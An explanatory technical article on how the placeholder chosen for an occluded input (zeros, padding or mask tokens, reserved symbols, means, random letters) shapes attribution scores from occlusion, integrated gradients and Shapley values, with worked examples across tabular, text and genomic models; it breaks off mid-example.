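# How to represent an occluded input: zeros, special tokens and categories, and their effect on attribution scores

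## What is occlusion, and why must something take the place of a hidden input?

A machine-learning model turns an input with many parts into an output. For example, a bank's model may use an applicant's income, age and postcode to estimate the probability of default, and a text classifier may use the words of a film review to estimate the probability that the review is favourable. Feature attribution divides one such output among the parts of the input, called "features", and gives each an attribution score that measures how much it contributed. Occlusion is the most direct way to compute this score. It hides one feature, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes.

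Hiding an input is a problem because the model still needs something in that position, and the score then depends partly on the placeholder the explainer chooses. A linear model is enough to show this.

### Two investments

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

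C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor puts 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, and the model predicts 115,000. The weight on x₂ is almost ten times the weight on x₁, so the next dollar is better invested in x₂. But x₁ contributed 105,000 of the predicted capital and x₂ only 10,000. The attribution scores discussed here measure how much each input contributed to this particular prediction, so x₁ gets the higher score.

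Write f for the model, x for the input and bᵢ for the placeholder in position i. The occlusion score is

score(i) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

In a linear model every term except the i-th cancels, which leaves the weight times the gap between value and placeholder:

score(i) = wᵢ·(xᵢ − bᵢ)

With bᵢ = 0, the placeholder disappears from the formula and the score is just weight times value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this familiar product is an implicit comparison with zero. Suppose we instead compare the investor with a typical client, who holds 80,000 in x₁ and 2,000 in x₂. The scores become 1.05 × 20,000 = 21,000 and 10 × (−1,000) = −10,000. The model, the investor and the prediction are unchanged, yet the second investment now counts against the total. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the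 first is relative to someone who invested nothing and the second to someone who invested the usual amounts.

A baseline is a reference input made up of placeholders, one for each position. A method compares the real input with this baseline.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

A known weakness of hiding one part at a time is that the scores can add up to more than the total change in the output. Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), with zeros as placeholders. Hiding either feature brings the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although hiding both features lowers the output by only 1. Two popular methods avoid this because their scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output on the input x and the output on the baseline b. This property is called completeness.

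The first of them is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed for neural networks. It moves the whole input along a straight line from the baseline b to x and accumulates the slope of the output with respect to each feature on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b), dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The baseline appears in the factor before the integral and also inside the integral, where it determines every intermediate point at which the method measures a slope. Software approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).

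Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's profit among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP framework on them. With d features in the role of the members, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. If the features are added in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly those in S are added before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when i is added.

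The baseline enters that formula through v. A firm can measure its profit on a day when an employee is absent, but a model has no output for "income and age, no postcode" until somebody defines one. The simplest definition takes the features in S from x and all the others from b. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) study this version, which they call Baseline Shapley, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A common alternative draws many baselines from the data and averages the results. Defenders of Shapley values often cite a theorem that no other scores have a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem loses its force when people can define v in so many ways and get very different scores.

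For a linear model, occlusion, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley all give feature i the score wᵢ·(xᵢ − bᵢ). Their scores differ when features interact. In the table below, the product example comes from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) and the minimum example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The occlusion scores follow from the definition above.

| Model and input | Baseline | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
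|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

In the bottom row, the choice of method changes the scores. The top two rows differ only in the baseline, and x₁ goes from an equal share to zero under all three methods because its value already equals its placeholder. Sarpong and Commey regard both sets of scores for the product as valid results of different comparisons. That seems right, but whoever publishes a score then needs to state the baseline, so that readers can tell which comparison was made.

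### Why not leave the input out?

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, surveyed 26 explanation methods that remove features and found that each needs a convention for doing so, because most models require all of their features to make a prediction. To test a subset of features, an explainer needs a different function that accepts any subset and ignores the values outside it. It usually builds this function from the existing model by filling in the missing values. Classic occlusion fills them in with zeros. Other methods use a default that the user picks, or average the model's output over values drawn from data.

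Retraining the model without the feature and comparing the two versions avoids the need for a placeholder. But covering every subset of 20 features would take over a million models, and Chen and colleagues object that such a collection doesn't really explain the original model. A developer can also train a model from the start to handle missing features. This works well where it is possible, but it doesn't help someone who must explain a finished model.

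Even in a linear model, removing the term wᵢ·xᵢ from the formula gives the same output as setting xᵢ to 0, so leaving an input out is equivalent to replacing it with zero. Most text models accept sequences of varying length, so an explainer can delete a word without putting anything in its place. But deletion makes the word's neighbours adjacent and moves every later word up one position, so the model processes a new, shorter sentence rather than the original with one word hidden.

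Software can set the replacement value, or baseline, without anyone noticing. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, has an occlusion tool that replaces every hidden feature with zero if the user supplies no baseline, according to its documentation, *Feature Ablation*.

### What the model receives

Whether zero is a sensible placeholder depends on the form the model receives the input in, which is rarely the form a person would write down.

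Developers often standardise a numerical column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean age is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, an age of 50 enters the model as 1, and a 0 stands for an age of 40.

The crudest way to encode categories is with integers, such as 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue. A zero placeholder then means "red". Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the resulting scores can be, using a linear model that makes a prediction for a man from his height, weight and gender. With a zero baseline, gender scores 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the developer adjusts the model to keep all its predictions the same. An analyst would conclude in the first case that being male made no difference, and in the second that it lowered the prediction.

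A one-hot vector avoids ordering the categories. It has one position per category, with a 1 for the category present and 0 elsewhere, so red is (1, 0, 0) and green is (0, 1, 0). The vector (0, 0, 0) matches no category. Sundararajan and colleagues used this kind of baseline for a chemistry model. They set the one-hot vector for each atom's type (carbon, oxygen, sulphur and so on) to zero.

Neural networks that process text split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Categories in a table can have embeddings too. Ancona and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews, using an embedding of 32 numbers for each of the 5,000 most frequent words. They hid a word by setting all 32 numbers to zero.

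Text models also have special tokens that seem suited to replacing a hidden word. Networks process sequences in batches, which generally need sequences of equal length, so software fills up the short ones with a padding token. Ancona and colleagues padded their shorter reviews to a maximum of 500 words. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each position gathers information from other positions through a weighted average called attention. An attention mask sets the weight of chosen positions to zero, usually to keep padding out of the computation. To hide a word, one can therefore replace it with a padding token and leave the position active, or switch the position off in the attention mask. These operations differ because, if the mask always excluded padding during training, an active padding token gives the network an embedding it never learned to use.

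Developers of models such as BERT replace some tokens in the training text with a mask token and train the model to predict the originals, so the model has been trained on many examples of this token in place of a hidden word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers it to the padding token for that reason. Other models, such as GPT-2, have no mask token.

### A placeholder that is also a value

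Ancona and colleagues identified the problem underneath all these choices. An explainer has to take the baseline from the space of possible inputs, because the model accepts nothing else. The same number can then be a placeholder for something hidden or a real value that happens to coincide with it, and the model has no means of telling which. (A field that was empty in the original data adds a third possibility.)

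Confusing a placeholder with a real value causes two errors. The model treats the placeholder as real information, so it processes a hidden age as an age of 40, or a hidden colour as red. And a real value that equals the placeholder scores zero however much it matters, since xᵢ − bᵢ = 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline assigns that reading no importance.

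Ancona and colleagues nevertheless kept zero, calling the choice reasonable, although arbitrary. Their reason was that in a network without additive constants, whose activation functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class. Real networks do have such constants, but their output at zero is often still small. This argument applies to an input that is entirely zero, however, whereas occlusion zeroes one part and leaves the rest unchanged. A near-zero output for the all-zero input doesn't show how the network will respond to a partly zeroed one.

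A placeholder that no real input could contain is unlikely to be mistaken for a real value. An all-zero embedding comes close to this. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid text, but report that it works well as a baseline. Their explanation is that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero becomes the limit of unimportance. However, a placeholder unlike any real value produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the training data. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Researchers call this missingness bias when the changes are systematic. Choosing a placeholder therefore usually means trading the risk that the model treats it as a real value against the risk that it makes the input too strange.

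### Three tests of a set of scores

To judge the attribution scores that different placeholders produce, studies of text models mostly rely on three measures. Each uses p(x), the probability the model assigns to its predicted class on the full text, and r, the words with the highest attribution scores.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define two of them:

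comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the words that supposedly mattered should hurt the prediction. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them. For sufficiency low values are good, since the top words should support the prediction almost by themselves. The third test, the log-odds change, puts the drop on a logarithmic scale. In its usual form for text it is

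log-odds change = log p(x without r) − log p(x)

averaged over many texts, and more negative values are better. Despite the name, this form compares probabilities rather than odds. If a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the top words and 0.85 on the top words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60, sufficiency is 0.05 and the log-odds change is about −1.10.

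The results depend on how many words count as "top". Enguehard masks 20% of the words, following the experimental design of Sanyal and Ren's *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021). DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over cuts at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They report results for random scores as a reference point, which is needed because the absolute numbers vary a good deal with the model and the dataset. On film reviews, scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the text, reached an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. All three tests also hide words, so whoever runs them must again choose between deleting the words and replacing them with a placeholder.

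## How can an occluded input be told apart from an empty one?

Tables often have missing values, for example when a customer leaves a field blank or a sensor fails. The developer has to choose a code for missing values before training the model. If an explainer later uses the same code to hide a recorded value, the model receives the same input whether nobody recorded the value or the explainer hid it.

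An occluded input can be told apart from an empty one by giving it its own code. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (Badger, 2022) recommends this, with good reason. But if the code never appears in the training data, the model learns nothing about it, and the attribution score depends on how an untrained part of the network responds.

### Table rows as strings of characters

Preparing a table for a neural network normally takes many decisions about scaling, categories and missing values. To avoid these decisions, Badger writes each row as a string of characters and gives the network a one-hot vector for each character.

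Badger gives each column a fixed number of places and fills the unused ones with a placeholder. If an empty field contributed no characters, everything after it would move to the left, and the network couldn't tell whether a "2" at the start of the string was the market number or the first digit of the date. His blog post *Structured Sequence Inputs* has the code for a dataset of deliveries. Its nine columns get 4, 1, 8, 5, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 places, 35 in all. The alphabet has 15 symbols: ten digits, a full stop, a space, a hyphen, a colon, and an underscore for "no character here". A row becomes 35 × 15 = 525 numbers. In the three-place column for the number of deliverers, 33 becomes "33_" and a missing value becomes "___".

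A "0" in the unused places would look like a real zero. An all-zero vector or a reserved character such as the underscore avoids this. Badger found no significant difference in model performance between the two. That is unsurprising, because the training rows contain short entries and gaps, so the network can learn to handle either code.

### A separate symbol for hidden characters

Badger reasons similarly that the occluding character must differ from every character in the dataset, because a familiar one would add information of its own. In Control 1, one of his test tasks, the correct output is ten times the number of deliverers, so a perfect model gives 330 for "33_". If a zero replaces the second 3, the model receives "30_" and outputs 300, so the digit scores 30. If an underscore replaces it, the model receives "3__" and outputs 30, so the digit scores 300. Both scores come from comparing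 33 with another valid number.

*Interpretable Deep Learning*, the companion post on Badger's blog, distinguishes hidden fields from empty ones because whether a field was filled in can be the most informative thing about it. If the explainer hides an empty field with the code for "empty", the input doesn't change, so the field scores zero even if the prediction depends on its being empty. Badger's code therefore keeps the underscore for empty places and sets hidden ones to all zeros. He also mentions adding one position to each one-hot vector for a special occlusion symbol. A developer who already uses the all-zero vector for absent characters needs that symbol, because zeroing a character would mark it as absent.

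To test the method on Control 1, Badger moved a window two characters wide along the row, one place at a time. He hid both characters and recorded the absolute change in output:

v = |f(x) − f(x with the two characters hidden)|

He assigned this number to both characters, then divided all the scores in the row by the largest. The two-character window is a compromise. If only one character is hidden, the network may still get enough information from the rest of the field, while a wide window overlaps neighbouring columns. After training, the positions in the deliverers column were usually among the highest-scoring. The columns for busy deliverers and total orders also scored fairly high, as Badger had expected, because those numbers tend to rise and fall with the number of deliverers.

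Occlusion with a distinct placeholder can find the right column, but the experiment doesn't test the rule about placeholders. Badger didn't compare the occlusion scores with those from a different placeholder. He compared the reserved character with the all-zero vector only on the accuracy of models trained on each. Dividing by the maximum also removes the overall size of the effect, so a placeholder that doubled every change in output would leave the final scores unchanged. The output in Control 1 depends on a number rather than on whether a field is filled, so it couldn't have revealed the error that the separate symbol is meant to prevent.

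### Two codes, two sets of scores

For example, suppose a model outputs 0.8 when the field "Amount" is empty and 0.3 when it is filled, whatever the amount. We score the field in one row where it is empty and one where it is filled, using the absolute change in the output, as Badger does.

| Placeholder for "Amount" | Output with the field hidden | Score in the empty row | Score in the filled row |
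|---|---|---|---|
| The code for "empty" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A distinct code that the model treats as "filled" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the code for "empty", we compare each row with one in which nobody entered an amount. The empty row is already like that, so it scores 0. With the distinct code, we in effect compare each row with one in which somebody did enter an amount, so the filled row scores 0 instead.

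Badger's argument for a separate symbol considers only the empty row. Here the symbol moves the score of 0 from the empty row to the filled one, so if most rows have an amount, an analyst who follows his rule could get 0 for nearly all of them and conclude that the field is irrelevant. An explainer who uses the code for "empty" has chosen to compare with an empty field, whereas the comparison with a filled field arises only because the model happened to respond to an unfamiliar code as if the field were filled. The model might equally have output 0.55, in which case both rows would score 0.25.

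*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes the same blind spot when the baseline is all zeros and features are coded 1 for present and 0 for absent. One remedy is to use the observation in the data that is furthest from the current one as the baseline. In our example, this compares the empty row with a filled one and the filled row with an empty one, so both score 0.5. This removes the blind spot, but different rows now have different baselines, which makes their scores harder to compare.

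### What the first layer does with a new symbol

How will a network respond to a code that it never met in training? The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. Each place in the row contains a single 1, so the multiplication just picks one column of W per place:

h = Wx + b = b + w(1, s₁) + w(2, s₂) + …

Here w(p, s) is the column for symbol s in place p. Training adjusts that column using the gradient of the loss L, which measures the model's error:

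∂L/∂w(p, s) = x(p, s) · ∂L/∂h

The factor x(p, s) is 1 if place p holds symbol s and 0 if it doesn't. For a symbol that never occurs in that place, the gradient is therefore zero at every step, and the column keeps the random numbers it started with. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the resulting length of an unused embedding after T steps, and the same formula holds for our column:

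‖w after T steps‖ = ‖w at the start‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ the strength of the decay.

Even Badger's underscore can have this problem. It is common in the last place of the deliverers column, since most numbers are short, but it occurs in the first place only when the whole field is empty. If every training row has a value in that column, the weights for an underscore in the first place are as untrained as those for a new symbol.

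An all-zero vector avoids the random numbers because it adds nothing to the sum. But every training row had exactly one symbol in each place, so the network was never trained on a sum with a missing term. The simplest possible model of the "Amount" example outputs b plus the weight for either "empty" or "filled". The three versions below all predict 0.8 for an empty field and 0.3 for a filled one.

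| Weight for "empty" | Weight for "filled" | b | Output for an all-zero vector | Score in the empty row | Score in the filled row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The all-zero vector can act like a filled field, an empty field or neither, depending on the version of the model. We can't tell which version we have from any amount of ordinary data, because they all make the same predictions on real rows. The version that training produces depends on the starting weights and on details such as weight decay. I think the most serious objection to a placeholder outside the data is that attribution scores can vary between models that agree on every possible row.

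### Unused tokens in language models

Looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix, so the argument also applies to language models. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use it to detect tokens that barely appeared in a model's training data. In models with separate input and output embedding matrices, the input embeddings of such tokens stay at a low initial value or decay towards zero.

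Liu and colleagues measured this decay in the open model OLMoE-1B-7B. They found 251 tokens with embeddings near zero, none of which occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training text. All but one of these embeddings had a length between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², whereas the embeddings of tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. A special occlusion symbol whose embedding has shrunk this much is practically an all-zero vector, so it no longer matters which of the two an explainer uses.

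The architecture determines whether a near-zero vector stays small in later layers. In a transformer, the first attention layer adds information from earlier tokens, so the position soon has a vector of normal size. In gated architectures such as Mamba, the vector at a position also controls how much earlier information gets through. A near-zero vector blocks most of that information and can stay small for many layers. Liu and colleagues, who were investigating training failures, found that gradients at such positions can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude. A gradient-based attribution score at such a position would also be useless.

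Some models use one matrix both to read tokens and to predict the next one. In these models an unused token does receive gradients, because training lowers the probability of every token that isn't the right answer. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) proves that the vectors of unused tokens then draw together if training includes weight decay, the final layer's inputs have a limited size, and the model already gives these tokens very little probability. The paper also reports signs of this collapse in the Gemma 3 models, which come with 99 unused tokens for developers to adapt. If a developer reserves one unused token for "empty" and another for "hidden" but trains the model on neither, the two have almost the same vector, so the model can hardly distinguish them.

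A token's name is also poor evidence that it is unused. Land and Bartolo found that some mask tokens they expected to be completely untrained had apparently occurred in training, probably because code repositories and guides to language models mention them in ordinary text.

### DNA and protein sequences

Biologists who explain sequence models face the same difficulty, and many have given up on a distinct placeholder. A DNA model often receives each base as a one-hot vector of four numbers, for A, C, G and T. An all-zero vector could be used to hide a base, but it often already stands for an unknown base, written N, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*. *ETNet*, a model that predicts interactions between regulatory stretches of DNA, uses this encoding.

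This collision is less harmful than the one in Badger's tables, because "unknown base" is close to what occlusion is meant to represent. But it helps only if the training sequences contained enough Ns for the model to learn from. Otherwise the all-zero vector lies outside the data. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* points out that a network can behave arbitrarily there. High test accuracy doesn't rule this out, since the test sequences are one-hot vectors too.

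Linder, La Fleur and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inference of nonlinear feature attributions with Scrambling Neural Networks*, introduced a method that fills hidden positions with random letters instead. They developed it further in *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks*. A second network, the Scrambler, gives each position i of a sequence an importance score Sᵢ. The score determines how random the letter in that position becomes:

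probabilities of the letters at i = softmax(log b + Sᵢ · xᵢ)

In this formula, b is a background distribution (in their experiments, the average letter frequencies in the training data), and softmax turns the numbers into probabilities. Suppose all four bases are equally common and the real base is A. A score of 0 leaves A with a probability of 25%, so the position is fully hidden. A score of 3 raises it to 87%, and a very high score makes A almost certain. The method draws sequences from these probabilities, 32 at a time by default, and runs the original model on them.

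Linder and colleagues train the Scrambler in two versions. The inclusion version looks for the smallest set of positions that preserves the prediction when all the others are randomised, and the occlusion version looks for the smallest set that destroys the prediction when randomised. Both can handle redundant features, which the usual method of hiding one part at a time misses. For example, a stretch of RNA may contain two start signals, either of which is enough to suppress the production of a protein. Changing only one leaves the prediction as it was, so each appears irrelevant on its own, and the occlusion version has to randomise both to destroy the prediction.

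Linder and colleagues also found that random letters worked better than other ways of hiding a position. The most convincing test used pairs of artificial proteins that bind to each other through networks of hydrogen bonds. The designers had placed the bonds themselves, so the researchers could check the attribution scores against known positions. One version of the Scrambler reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.61 (1 would be perfect), significantly better than the other methods. In the protein experiments, random letters consistently beat the other masks, and replacing hidden positions with average values gave poor explanations. Other tests keep the top-scoring letters and randomise the rest. These are weaker evidence because they hide letters in much the same way as the Scrambler does.

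The artificial proteins have a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids and whose starting point depends on the sequence's length, so Linder and colleagues used a separate background distribution for each length. They also describe more elaborate options, such as letter frequencies that depend on the neighbouring letters, but found that simple averages were good enough for the models they tested.

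Shuffling is a simpler way to keep an occluded input similar to real data. The genomics toolkit tangermeme removes the signal from a region by rearranging its letters. For gradient-like scores, its *deep lift shap* function by default compares a sequence with 20 shuffled versions of itself, each with the same frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs.

All these methods break Badger's rule. A random letter is an ordinary letter, and with four equally common bases it matches the original a quarter of the time. Nothing in the input shows that a letter is hidden, and the explainer has to average over many draws to find the effect of hiding it. In the "Amount" example, suppose 20% of rows are empty. Filling the hidden field with values from random rows gives an average output of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, so the empty row scores 0.40 and the filled row 0.10. Both scores are nonzero, and both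 rest on the kinds of input the model was trained on.

A placeholder that is distinct from the data can still be in-distribution for the model if the developer includes it in training, as a missing category in a table or as a mask token. In *Prediction of antibody binding to SARS-CoV-2 RBDs*, for instance, a mask token replaced randomly chosen amino acids throughout the model's training.

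## What does a zero mean for a numerical input?

A developer can add an extra code for "hidden" to a categorical column, but in a numerical column, any number that replaces a hidden income or blood pressure is also a value on the column's scale. Zero is the usual choice, and its meaning depends on whether the developer rescaled the column before training.

### Raw zeros and standardised zeros

Suppose a model predicts reoffending partly from a defendant's number of prior convictions, which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5. If the model receives the raw count, a zero placeholder means no convictions. If the developer standardised the column, a zero means three convictions, and a clean record becomes (0 − 3) / 5 = −0.6. For a defendant with no convictions, replacing the raw count with zero changes nothing, so the feature gets a score of 0. Replacing the standardised count with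 zero raises the number of convictions from none to three, so the feature gets a negative score if convictions raise the predicted risk.

A raw zero is a real quantity that can sometimes have a large influence on the output. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks that simulate physical systems, gives two examples. In a model of heat, zero means no heat, which is a sensible way to represent an absent region. In a model of fluid flowing through a porous material, a permeability of zero blocks the flow, so hiding a region has the same effect as putting a wall there. The paper recommends using a mean for quantities such as permeability and density, which can't be zero. In two simulations, it found hardly any difference in faithfulness between the zero and mean baselines. But each baseline had its own reference scores, so the result shows that the method works about equally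 well with either and gives little reason to prefer one.

What a raw zero means can also depend on the unit. If a risk score rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius, a zero baseline gives a patient's temperature of 37 °C an attribution score of 3.7. Converting the column to Fahrenheit, and adjusting the weight to keep every prediction the same, changes the attribution score for the same temperature to about 5.5. A baseline of normal body temperature gives 0 in both units.

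### Blind spots and distant values

An input that equals its placeholder always scores zero, so changing the placeholder only changes which value this happens to. A raw zero is often at the end of a column's range, where it affects few rows. A standardised zero is the column's mean, and it often affects more rows because many columns have most of their values near the mean.

Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for every mmol/L of blood glucose, and a patient's reading is 7.8, which is also the mean in the hospital's sample. With the mean as the baseline, glucose gets an attribution score of 0.1 × (7.8 − 7.8) = 0. With a healthy baseline of 5.0, it gets 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. With a baseline of zero, it gets 0.78, but no living patient has a glucose level of zero. The score of 0 is correct as a comparison with the hospital's other patients, since glucose doesn't explain why this patient's risk differs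 from theirs. But a doctor who wants to know what is wrong with the patient needs the 0.28.

Averaging over baselines from the data doesn't always help. If half the sample has a reading of 5.0 and half has 10.6, the patient scores 0.28 against the first group and −0.28 against the second, and the average is again 0. In a linear model, averaging the scores over sampled baselines gives the same result as using the mean baseline. The two can differ when the response is nonlinear. If risk rises by 0.1 per mmol/L in both directions from the patient's reading of 7.8, the patient scores −0.28 against either group, so the average correctly shows that this reading lowers the risk. The mean baseline still gives 0.

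The opposite error is to overrate values that lie far from the baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) show in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that many attribution methods can be written as terms of a Taylor expansion, which approximates the model by its slopes and curvatures. The simplest term is the slope at the real input times the distance from the baseline. Suppose risk is flat up to a glucose of 10 and then rises by 0.1 per mmol/L. For a patient at 11 and a baseline of 5, slope times distance gives 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, although the risk rose by only 0.1. Integrated gradients gives the correct 0.1 because it measures the slope along the whole path from 5 to 11.

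Even a method that follows the path gives high scores to quantities that are normally far from zero, such as the body temperature above. Sarpong and Commey describe this as confusing "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Deng and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to average over several baselines so that no single one dominates the result.

### An early test on five tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues compared six baselines on tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021). Their five datasets have between 11 and 561 features and cover sensor readings of human activity, card fraud, crime rates in US communities, spam emails and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They tested four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from the baseline back through a network), and two versions of SHAP.

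For each combination, they replaced the top K percent of features with random noise and measured the fall in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A steep fall means that the attribution method had found features the model relies on. They report two groups rather than a strict order:

| Baseline | How it is built | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Random rows from the training data | Good |
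| Gaussian | The row itself plus normally distributed noise | Good |
| Constant | The same fixed value for every row | Good |
| Blurred | Each feature averaged with its neighbours, over 1,000 random column orders | Good, almost identical to constant |
| Uniform | Random values from each feature's valid range | Poor |
| Maximum distance | The row furthest from the one being explained | Poor |

The poor baselines often struggled to beat a random one. On the fraud data, all six did equally well.

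Haug and colleagues give zero as their example of a constant baseline, but they standardised every continuous column, so a zero in those columns is the mean. The expectation baseline gives the same scores as the mean whenever the model is linear. The good result for a constant baseline therefore supports using an average value. It is not evidence about raw zeros, which could occur only in the columns with integer codes for categories.

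Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. That fits the failure of the uniform baseline, which does not depend on the distribution, and of the maximum-distance baseline, which may be an outlier. The Gaussian baseline fits this pattern less well, because its noise is centred on the row being explained rather than on the data as a whole. In a linear model, one draw from this baseline gives each feature a score equal to its weight times a random number, so the scores mostly reflect the size of the weights. Such scores may do well on a test that replaces features with noise.

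*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing raw zeros, because its models received numerical features without rescaling. It compared eight versions of Shapley values on five tabular risk datasets. One test removes the top features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The version with a zero baseline averaged 0.11 on this test and the version with a mean baseline 0.19 (lower is better). Zero had the best average of all eight versions, but the results varied too much between models and datasets (standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.13) for the gap to be reliable.

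They also showed the explanations to 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The group reviewed cases 3,735 times in all. The odds that a reviewer called an explanation clear were 0.57 times the average with the zero baseline and 1.17 times the average with the mean baseline. Neither baseline made decisions more accurate. The zero baseline's explanations were probably less clear because reviewers saw only the four features with the largest scores. Features whose ordinary values are far from zero can be among those four in case after case, even when nothing about them is unusual.

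### The furthest row and the decision boundary

The maximum-distance baseline, described earlier as a fix for the blind spot, did poorly in Haug and colleagues' test, and a small change in the input can also reverse the sign of its score. Suppose glucose readings in the data run from 3 to 20 mmol/L. For a patient at 11.4, the furthest reading is 20, so the score is 0.1 × (11.4 − 20) = −0.86. For a patient at 11.6, the furthest reading is 3, so the score is +0.86. A difference of 0.2 mmol/L turns glucose from a strongly protective factor into a strongly harmful one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes the related objection that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original input, so it doesn't represent missing information.

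In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues propose a baseline on the model's decision boundary. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted probability of default exceeds 0.5, the baseline should be an applicant with a prediction of 0.5. The scores then add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the threshold. In the glucose example, suppose doctors treat patients with a risk above 0.5 and our patient's risk is 0.58. The neutral glucose level is 7.0, where the predicted risk is 0.5, and the score of 0.08 is the amount by which glucose raises the patient's risk above the threshold.

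With several features, many different inputs give a prediction of 0.5. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down with a single number p between 0 and 1. They set each feature with a positive weight to quantile p of its column, and each feature with a negative weight to quantile 1 − p. At p = 0.6, for example, debt might be at its 60th percentile and income at its 40th. Raising p raises the prediction, so a search starting from p = 0 eventually reaches 0.5. This works directly for a network with one layer. For deeper networks, the method splits the network into many one-layer pieces and works backwards from the output, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

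Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit card defaults. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline moved the model's prediction steadily towards 0.5. This is weak evidence, since they define the neutral baseline by a prediction of 0.5. In a better test, they replaced the top features with averages, retrained the model and measured the loss of performance. Baselines sampled from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, followed by zero and neutral. The synthetic features had a mean of 0, so zero was again the average. On the credit card data, the neutral baseline did best.

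The neutral baseline therefore ranks features about as well as sampled data does. Its advantage is that the scores relate to a decision, which suits a rejected applicant who asks for reasons. It still has a blind spot, because a feature at its neutral value gets a score of zero. Izzo and colleagues also haven't extended it to regression, where there may be no decision threshold.

### Learned absence values

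Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, try to derive the right placeholder from the model itself. They split the output into contributions from sets of features that act together. For two features p and q, the joint contribution is

U(p, q) = v(p, q) − v(p) − v(q) + v(neither)

where v is the output when only the named features are present. Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs. The Shapley value of a feature is its own contribution plus an equal share of every joint contribution it takes part in.

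A poor baseline makes this breakdown needlessly complicated. Take f = (p − 2)(q − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is 1:

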